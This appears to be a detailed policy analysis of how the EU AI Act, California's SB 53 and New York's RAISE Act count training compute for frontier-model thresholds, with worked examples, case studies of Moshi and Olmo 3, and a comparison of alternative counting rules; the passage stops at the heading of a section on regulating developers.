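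The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its opening recitals give late technical standards and slow national preparations as reasons, and don't mention the compute threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Under Article 53(5), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it can also prescribe calculation methods for the documentation that developers keep.

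### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high and a much shorter counting rule. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the enacted text). The compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

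The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs, experiments or evaluations. If the list is complete, none of them count. But "shall include" may only set a minimum, in which case generating private training data could count as part of training the model. Experiments are hard to include under either reading, because a proxy run trains a different model from the one whose compute is measured under the statute.

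Most of the law's requirements apply only if a developer meets the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

A developer comes under the California law as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute. A failed run could therefore bring a developer under the law if the run was large enough on its own, even though its compute doesn't count toward the next model's total.

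The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend updates to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

New York's RAISE Act has the same counting rule, almost word for word, but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original had a second test for models, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes as more than $100 million in compute costs, but the final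 version dropped it. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

| Work | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of weights that the model reuses | Counts | Counts if it produced an earlier foundation model |
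| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Experiments and failed runs that leave only lessons for humans | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training distillation parents and reward models | Excluded | Not mentioned |

### A worked example

Suppose a developer records the following compute use for one model. The figures are invented, and one unit is 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 units.

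| Work | Compute used | EU count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 |
| Post-training | 1 | 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Discarded full-size run | 5 | 0 |
| Smaller experiments | 15 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **29** | **8.5** |

The compute counted under the EU rules is 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. The whole project used 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times the threshold. The final run used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the development multiplier (total compute divided by final-run compute) is 4.1 when the total includes synthetic data generation.

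The developer could still be above the threshold, though, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A reported 8.5 is acceptable even if the true figure could be as high as 11. The estimate would have to be below about 7.7 for the whole range to fall under 10.

The developer has to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the planned total is over the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it still has to monitor the total throughout the model's life. For example, if it releases the model and later adds 2 units of reinforcement learning, the count rises to 10.5 and it has to notify the Commission.

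The outcome may differ if another company does the extra training. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model may become a provider, particularly if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Two units are less than a third of 8.5, so the same training could put the original developer over the threshold but create no new duties for another company.

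Publishing the synthetic data would lower the count from 8.5 to 7. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the internet. That makes sense for data somebody else generated, but the exclusion as worded also covers data the developer generated and then released. If generating the data took 3.5 units instead of 1.5, releasing it would lower the count from 10.5 to 7 and take the model from above the threshold to below it.

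If we multiply every entry in the original accounts by ten, the result is the same at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model's count is below the threshold whether it excludes synthetic data (7 × 10²⁵) or includes it (8.5 × 10²⁵), while the whole project took 2.9 × 10²⁶. The two readings of the California statute would give different results if the developer had generated more data. If generating the data had taken 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.5 × 10²⁵, the model would be below the threshold on the reading that excludes synthetic data (7 × 10²⁵) and above it on the reading that includes it (1.05 × 10²⁶).

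### Moshi and Olmo 3 under the EU rule

Kyutai logged Moshi's compute in GPU-hours, which the European Commission's hardware formula converts into operations by multiplying chip time by peak speed and utilisation. The whole project took 3.26 million GPU-hours, including every experiment and failed run. With the Commission's peak speed for an H100, 989 trillion operations per second, and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that comes to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The chips would have had to average more than 86% of their peak speed to reach the threshold, far above the 41 to 43% that Olmo 3 achieved in pre-training. Excluding research compute therefore does not change Moshi's status under the threshold, even though its multiplier is one of the highest on record.

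The actual EU count for Moshi is much lower. Training Helium, the language model inside it, took about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, which counts because Moshi started from Helium's weights. The main model's final run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP at the same 40%. Together they come to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold.

Synthetic data hardly changes this. Kyutai generated more than 20,000 hours of conversation at 12.5 frames a second, or about 900 million frames. At two operations per parameter for each frame, a generator with 7 billion parameters would need roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to produce them. Even if Kyutai had discarded 99 conversations for each one it kept, generation would have added less than 1% to the count. Training the generator probably doesn't count, since its role resembles that of a distillation parent or an auxiliary model.

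Reused weights do matter at a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Such models carry lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Moshi generates speech, and its main model exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if Helium's training is included. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Helium's training probably counts, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, though one could argue that Helium's training updated a different one. Even if it does count, Moshi would be exempt if it could perform only a narrow set of tasks competently.

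Olmo 3 comes closer to the systemic-risk threshold. Its final runs took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. At the same utilisation, all 8.3 million GPU-hours, including experiments, come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. If the experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, the total would be 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. These totals cover several models in two sizes, so the figure for any single model would be lower.

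### When a discarded run comes back

The worked example adds nothing to the EU count for the failed full-size run, which is probably right, though the guidelines don't mention such a case. Their examples of excluded work are exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, and a footnote refers to "smaller experimental training runs" that may come before the large one. A full-size attempt that the developer hoped to release is neither small nor exploratory, but it seems to fall under the same exclusion if the developer keeps only the lessons from it. Hugging Face's abandoned first attempt at SmolLM3 would be an example.

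Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and they can put a checkpoint from a failed run to use. How much of the run then counts depends on the use. In the table, the discarded run took 5 units and the rest of the accounts are unchanged:

| Use of the discarded run | Added to the count | EU count |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 0 | 8.5 |
| Its last checkpoint becomes the starting point of the new run | 5 | 13.5 |
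| A checkpoint from 3 units in becomes the starting point | 3, possibly 5 | 11.5 or 13.5 |
| The discarded model writes private training text for the new one | Only the compute for writing the text | A little over 8.5 |
| The discarded model becomes a reward model | 0 | 8.5 |

If the developer goes back to the checkpoint at 3 units, the last 2 units probably don't count. The guidelines require developers to include the compute that trained the reused weights, and those 2 units came after the checkpoint. Starting from the checkpoint may also shorten the new run. If pre-training needs only 3 further units instead of 6, the count goes back to 8.5.

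How much compute to count is less clear when a developer reuses only part of a model, such as a few of its layers. One could argue for counting the whole earlier training run, since all of it shaped those layers, but that would be harsh if they made up 2% of the new model.

Lawyers also disagree about distillation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that a distilled or quantised version of a large model remains a general-purpose model if the large one was. For quantised versions, which store the model's weights with less precision, this follows from the rule on reused weights. But for distilled versions it conflicts with the exclusion for parent models, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The best argument for the law firm's view is that the Commission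 names distillation as one way a provider may develop a single model. If the small version counts as the same model, it might keep the large one's legal status without a new compute calculation. That argument is weaker if the large model never reached the market.

Under the American statutes, the compute used to train a reused checkpoint would probably count if the checkpoint was already a foundation model, because the failed run would then be the "original training run" and the new one a material modification. In the example, the total would be 12 units without synthetic data. If the example were scaled up tenfold, the model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold.

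### When AI agents learn the lessons

The exclusion for research also depends on who learns from it. Suppose AI agents design the 15 units of smaller experiments, interpret the results and change the training recipe, and no human researcher studies the findings. Read literally, the exclusion no longer applies, because the experiments didn't help "only through lessons learnt by humans". They then fall under the general rule because they contributed to the model's capabilities, and the count rises from 8.5 to 23.5. The model would cross the threshold even if only slightly more than a tenth of the 15 units were counted this way.

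On a looser reading, "by humans" only describes how research normally works, and the Commission is distinguishing knowledge from weights and data. If an agent finds a better learning rate, the final run is the same as if a researcher had found it. The literal reading would also count the compute used by the simple search programs that developers have long used to choose settings. It would be odd to count an automated search for the best learning rate but exclude a researcher's exploratory project.

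The looser reading is more consistent with the rest of the list, but the literal one is closer to the wording, since the Commission could have written only "lessons learnt". The Commission presents the exclusions as examples and expects the list to change with technology, so it could settle the matter with a short revision. Until then, a developer close to the threshold would be taking a risk by not counting experiments that only agents had studied.

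Many projects will fall in between. An agent might run 200 experiments and change its plans after each one, while a researcher reads a summary at the end and approves the new recipe. The researcher has learned something, but what the agent learned also shaped the later experiments, so it is hard to say that the compute helped *only* through human learning. A developer that wanted to keep the exclusion could have someone sign off on every change, and the Commission would then have to decide whether signing off counts as learning.

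On the literal reading, the compute for both the experiments and the agents' own reasoning would count. On the looser reading, neither would count unless the developer trained the new model on records of the agents' work. Those records would be private synthetic data, so the compute used to write them would count, including any that were discarded. It is uncertain whether the experiments they describe would also count, because the guidelines refer to the "forward passes used to generate the data", meaning the calculations a model does to produce its output, and an experiment that trains another model involves much more than forward passes.

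The California and New York definitions don't raise this problem, because they depend on which model the compute trained, regardless of who learned from it.

For now, the Commission relies mostly on developers to apply these distinctions correctly. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers sent European leaders an open letter about this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument: the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and the EU should be able to verify those declarations, including claims about compute use. Chip records alone wouldn't be enough to verify compute claims. To check the 8.5 units in the example, an inspector would also have to find out whether any weights from the discarded run survived, whether the synthetic data was public, and whether a person or an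 agent had learned from the experiments.

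## Whether leaving out exploration defeats the purpose of a threshold

Since compute-based laws exclude most exploration, it may seem that they must underestimate how dangerous some models are. The argument goes like this:

1. A threshold uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, and therefore for risk.
2. The compute it counts leaves out most development compute, above all for new components.
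3. A threshold therefore understates risk, above all for new components.

Risk here means large-scale harm. SB 53, for example, addresses catastrophes that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Both premises are roughly true. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the first by arguing that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, that lower loss tends to come with more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is exact. The records of Moshi and Olmo 3 support the second premise.

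It still doesn't follow that leaving out exploration defeats the purpose of a threshold, because a model's capabilities depend on its weights, not on how much compute its developer used to find out how to produce them. Suppose one laboratory needs 90 units of compute to find a good design and another guesses the same design at its first attempt. If both then do an identical final run of 10 units, they get identical weights. The two models will score the same on every test and be equally useful for misuse, although one project took 100 units and the other took 10. A third laboratory might use 90 units on ideas that all fail, then do a 10-unit final run with a standard recipe. Its total would also be 100, but its model could be worse than the other two.

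### The case for counting only the final run

Regulators can allow for exploration when they choose the threshold, without counting it for each model. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach to post-training, in which regulators count only pre-training compute but set the threshold according to what systems can do after post-training. If regulators decide that models with final runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP need scrutiny, the exploration behind those models has already contributed to the capabilities that worried them, so leaving exploration out of the next model's count keeps the comparison consistent. Regulators would make an error if they based the threshold on one model's total compute and applied it to another model's final run.

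Heim and Koessler also value training compute for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. A threshold based on training compute is also hard to evade, since cutting the compute of a final run usually makes the model worse.

Exploration is much easier to hide than final training. A developer could record its experiments under another project, or have another company do them, without changing the model. Counting all development compute would also discourage testing. Ablations and safety analyses for Moshi used about three times as much compute as its final training, so a developer close to a threshold on total compute could stay below it by doing fewer of them.

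The example of identical weights has a limit, because regulators have to guess a model's capability before anyone has tested it, and the amount of exploration might help them. If two final runs are the same size, the one with years of experiments behind it probably produces the better model. But the amount of exploration is weak evidence about any particular model. Moshi's main model had a multiplier of about 40, yet Moshi's EU count is only about 1.5% of the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that copies a design can also get the same capability with hardly any exploration of its own.

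New components do cast doubt on the first premise. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold for a specialised field makes sense only if scaling laws hold there. They are unsure whether scaling laws hold for biological design tools, which also take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. The same doubt applies to any component without an established scaling law. Final-run compute is a poor guide to such a component's capability, and adding the compute from thousands of experiments would not improve the estimate.

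### How a fixed threshold ages

Exploration does weaken a threshold over time, because it teaches developers how to get more capability from each FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C FLOP when the law was written takes

C / gᵗ

after t years. The estimate that Barnett cites puts g at about 3. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. They combined results from many benchmarks into one measure, without assuming how capability grows with time or compute.

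| Years after the threshold was set | Compute for the same capability, threefold gains | Compute for the same capability, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would be as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start of that period.

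These rates may not hold at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest gains grow with compute, so a rate measured on frontier models could be too high for small ones. Better data and engineering tricks also contribute to these rates, and neither necessarily takes much exploration. Outsiders accounted for about half of the compute used in the published research behind DeepSeek-V3, so a developer's own records would not include all the exploration that its model benefited from.

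Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds will become outdated. They regard the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast regulators might need to lower a threshold, because the risk from a given capability can also change. Society may learn to cope with the capability, or AI may help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Better understanding could even justify raising the threshold. The EU AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason for the Commission to amend its threshold.

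### What recent models show

GPT-5 is an example of a more capable model with a smaller final run. Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The main reason was better post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to spend more compute on post-training. Tripling it raised total compute by only 2%, from 101 to 103 units, but improved the model at least as much as tripling pre-training would have.

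Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the figure depends on the benchmark. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. At a constant price per FLOP, this would reduce a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁵, about the same reduction as two years of threefold annual gains.

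Epoch AI thought that GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025. It also suspected that OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a larger model because it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Epoch AI expected the fall in final-run compute to be temporary, because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon use about as much compute as pre-training, and further growth would then noticeably increase the total. Its best guess was that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

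Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 is more direct evidence, because it came from the developer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed McCandlish's statement that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its internal research. As the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compute would still be perhaps the developer's most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

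On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the disclosed figure includes post-training and sees it as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same thread that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves open the possibility that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under California's law, so Anthropic could be covered even if most of its models fall below it.

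Nesov also argued that the effect on monitoring depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities originally took. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Those numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a threefold efficiency gain doesn't automatically make a capability available to everyone.

The frontier seems to have moved much less in compute than in capability. Heim and Koessler placed it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in mid-2024. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times GPT-4's compute. Many of the 2026 Claude models evidently still fall within Heim and Koessler's range or below it. The American threshold of 10²⁶ comes from an October 2023 executive order, since revoked, that was meant to capture only models more powerful than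 any that then existed. Developers have since built far more capable models without necessarily reaching that threshold.

### Was Hooker right?

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and argues that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. They argued that a threshold should only be an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, with evaluations then used to decide what safeguards a model needs. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. The Institute for Law & AI gave California's policymakers a similar answer in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It agreed that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, but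 concluded that governments should update them, as they do in other fields.

Hooker's warning about the speed of change has held up better. Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training, and they left it out of their recommended count partly because it usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Reasoning models soon showed how much post-training could improve a model. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pre-training loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic didn't test every model under the same conditions. Still, the EU and American laws were right to count reinforcement learning.

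Using the threshold as an initial filter answers only part of Hooker's objection. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, evaluations can show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. Efficiency gains produce the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and the rules may not require anyone to evaluate it. The European Commission can respond by designating a model below its threshold, but in California the legislature would have to change the definition.

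Counting exploration would have helped only temporarily. If a developer's total compute is five times that of its final run, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on total compute would cover final runs above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the final-run threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same effect without requiring records of every experiment. Either change would offset about 18 months of efficiency gains at the threefold rate, or 11 months at the sixfold rate. After that, the threshold would be as outdated as it was before the change. A total-compute rule would become outdated more slowly if exploration kept growing faster than final runs, as it may have done at OpenAI in 2025.

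A threshold on total development compute would also treat equally capable models differently. If experiments run at half the utilisation of final runs, a project with Moshi's ratio of experiments to final training would reach a total of 10²⁶ FLOP with a final run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A project with SmolLM3's ratio would reach the same total with a final run of 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as large.

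A drawback of lowering the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls is that it would soon apply to startups and universities. At Heim and Koessler's assumed price of $1.80 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $126 million. (They give $70 million, which would need utilisation of about 70%.) They also cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with threefold yearly efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of the same capability to about $7 million after two years, or to less than $2 million with sixfold yearly gains.

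This is already a political dispute. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心. A tenfold reduction would offset about 2.1 years of gains of threefold a year, or 1.3 years of gains of sixfold a year. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected in October that a draft federal bill with that number would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments for the state's first annual review, but limited it to comments received before June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures.

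### Finding developers with large budgets

Legislators also use compute thresholds to avoid burdening small companies. Heim and Koessler list this among the advantages of training compute, because large training runs are expensive. Their cost figures cover only the main training run and exclude staff and other computing.

If a threshold is meant to identify developers with the most money, leaving out exploration can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose developer A spends $114 million on a final run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% of its research compute spending. Developer B spends $139 million on a final run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is half of its research compute spending. A spends $1.14 billion on research compute in total and B spends $278 million, yet only B exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A final run above the threshold is good evidence that a developer has money, but a regulator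 can infer very little from a final run below it.

California's revenue test does not correct this. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue minimum to spare smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A company must meet both the compute and revenue thresholds to be covered, so the revenue test can exempt small companies but cannot bring A under the law. It also exempts a laboratory that has billions from investors but little revenue.

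As chips improve and compute gets cheaper, smaller developers can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes worse at singling out rich developers and can cover more small companies each year. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the same threshold can miss a growing number of such models.

### Overseeing models that stay inside the laboratory

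Developers don't release some of their most capable models, at least at first. Anthropic's December disclosure included three unreleased models. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan identified the unreleased model with the lowest pre-training loss as the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

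If a company never releases such a model, all the compute used to train it is development compute. A law can still cover the model by applying the threshold to its own training run, without counting that compute towards another model. California's law can do this because it applies from the start of training. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a model kept for internal research may carry no duties under the Act. The gap in Europe comes mainly from that exclusion and would remain even if the Commission counted exploration.

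A single small proxy run is rarely dangerous, but thousands of them can speed up a laboratory's progress, particularly if AI agents design them. Suppose a company spends 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments, none larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. No threshold for individual models would apply to these experiments, even if they made the company's next model far more capable.

A final-run threshold misses nearly all exploration, which is what anyone monitoring the pace of research needs to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates its compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents.

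### Reporting energy use

The original argument is most clearly sound for energy reporting. Two identical models are equally capable however much compute their developers used on experiments, but those experiments also used electricity and caused emissions. A report that covers only the final run leaves out most of the energy use and emissions from development.

A report covering only the final training run would count 0.2 of the 5 gigawatt-hours the Moshi project used. For Olmo 3, it would count 647 tonnes of carbon emissions out of roughly 4,080, a total that includes emissions from generating synthetic data. The error is largest for new components because they have the highest ratio of total development compute to final-run compute.

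The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in their technical documentation (Annex XI). Providers have to give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so Kyutai and the Allen Institute would probably not have to report anything for Moshi or Olmo 3.

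The annex doesn't specify whether a model's energy consumption includes failed runs and experiments. A provider could reasonably read this term as covering only training energy. The Act allows an estimate based on computing resources when energy consumption is unknown, so a provider might also be tempted to reuse the compute total it calculated for the systemic-risk threshold. That total leaves out exploration for reasons related to capability, and those reasons don't apply to energy use. The Commission could settle the question by prescribing a calculation method under Article 53(5).

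Adding the missing FLOP would still give too low a figure if the provider converted them at the final run's efficiency. The conversion is

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) × power per chip

Performing 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s that draw 0.7 kilowatts each uses about 4.9 gigawatt-hours at 40% utilisation, counting only the chips. If experiments reach only 20% utilisation and the chips draw the same power, the same number of operations uses 9.8 gigawatt-hours. Direct power readings avoid the need to estimate utilisation, but the provider still has to decide how to divide the energy of shared experiments among its models.

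## Other measures a rule could use, and how each fails

California's annual review has to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can check. A good measure should also be hard to game and should catch dangerous models without catching harmless ones. Regulators have five main alternatives to a threshold on final-run compute. They could count all of a project's compute, multiply the final run's compute by a standard figure, regulate developers instead of models, test capabilities directly, or only require developers to report the compute they used.

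### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for a broad count. They want to stop developers from making a model look small by leaving out work it depended on, and they propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on technical work upstream of the final system, including data preparation, discarded training runs and teacher models for distillation.
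2. Leave out existing open resources that the developer gets for free.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough.
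7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a much narrower count in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. It would leave out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them, and it would leave out operations that developers repeat to save memory. It would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, whereas the EU allows an error of 30%. If several versions of one model crossed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each six-month period.

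Casper and colleagues object that under the Forum's rules, a developer could train a small model on a large one's outputs and never count the large one. They read the European Commission's draft guidelines as counting such teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude them.

The earlier worked example shows how much these rules differ. The developer's model took 29 units of compute (one unit is 10²⁴ FLOP). Suppose the developer trains a second model from scratch to the same design. With no new experiments and no failed run, the second model takes only 9 units: 7 for training, 1.5 for synthetic data and 0.5 for evaluations.

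| Counting rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 7 | 7 |
| EU guidelines | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Casper and colleagues, without the smaller experiments | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Casper and colleagues, with the smaller experiments | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| All compute | 29 | 9 |

The Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data, so its row is calculated on the assumption that the Forum would leave it out. The rows for Casper and colleagues count the evaluations as safety work. With a threshold of 10 units, both versions of their count would cover the first model and miss the second, although the two models are nearly identical. The result also depends on what the developer releases. If it keeps the first model private and releases only the second, the first model's compute counts as development compute for the second, whose total rises from 9 units to 38.

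Casper and colleagues recognise that near-identical models are a problem. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead, but leave the details to others. A family defined by shared weights wouldn't include the second model here, because the developer trained it from scratch. A family defined by shared design would include it, but regulators would need a way to decide when two designs are similar enough.

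The table gives two versions of Casper and colleagues' count because they say it is unclear whether basic research, which may include the smaller experiments, should count towards a model that later uses the results. A developer could exploit this by recording the 15 units of experiments under a separate research project, which would cut the total from 29 to 14. If it moved the discarded run there too, the total would be 9, below the threshold. Splitting the work between formal partners wouldn't help, because their definition of a developer includes companies in a formal partnership, but a single company still decides where one of its projects ends and another begins.

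A model's measured development cost can depend enormously on which work is counted. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning examples. They put the final training at less than $1,000, and the total at close to $1 billion if it includes all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek. The first figure is probably a little low, since one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs about $2,700 at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. Even at $2,700, the total is several hundred thousand times the cost of the final training.

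The exemption for safety work avoids discouraging tests, but it gives developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check, but this may be hard to provide. Moshi's published breakdown puts ablations and safety analyses in one category, so even this unusually detailed record doesn't show how much compute would be exempt.

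Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources conflicts with the EU's approach. If a developer takes another company's open model that took 20 units to train and adds 2 units of its own, the EU count is 22 and the count under their rule is 2. They reason that the open model's capabilities are already available to everyone without effort. They would consider counting resources that the developer had released within about six months before starting the project. That would mostly close the gap in the EU rules that lets a developer lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data, though a developer could still keep the data out of the count by waiting seven months after publishing it to start the project.

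### Multiplying the final run by a standard figure

A regulator could avoid this bookkeeping by estimating total compute from the final run. Developers could calculate the estimate before training, auditors wouldn't need records of experiments, and moving research between projects wouldn't change the estimate.

A rule could estimate total development compute by multiplying final-run compute by a fixed number, but no single multiplier fits the evidence. The measured ratios of total to final-run compute range from about 1.5 for the early OLMo models to 5.6 for Olmo 3, 26 for Moshi as a whole and about 110 for Moshi's tokenizer. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost comes before the final run, which would imply a multiplier of up to 10. For ratios between 1.5 and 110, a multiplier of 13 keeps the largest proportional error as small as possible, but it would still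 be wrong by a factor of more than eight at either end. For whole projects, where the ratios run from 1.5 to 26, the best multiplier is about 6, which could be wrong by a factor of about four.

Using a standard multiplier in a threshold would be pointless, because lowering the threshold for the final run has the same effect. Different multipliers for standard and novel components would change which models the rule covers, but they would give developers an incentive to call their components standard. There is no accepted test of novelty for checking those claims.

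A multiplier could be more useful in energy reporting, as a default for developers without adequate records. For ordinary language models, a default of about 3 would be within a factor of two of the multipliers for both the early OLMo models and Olmo 3. But if developers could choose between the default and their own records, only those with multipliers below the default would submit records. Suppose two developers each have a final run of one unit, with true multipliers of 1.5 and 26. With a default of 5, they would report 6.5 units in total (1.5 + 5) instead of 27.5. A regulator could prevent this by setting the default high enough that almost every developer would gain from keeping records.

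### Regulating the developer

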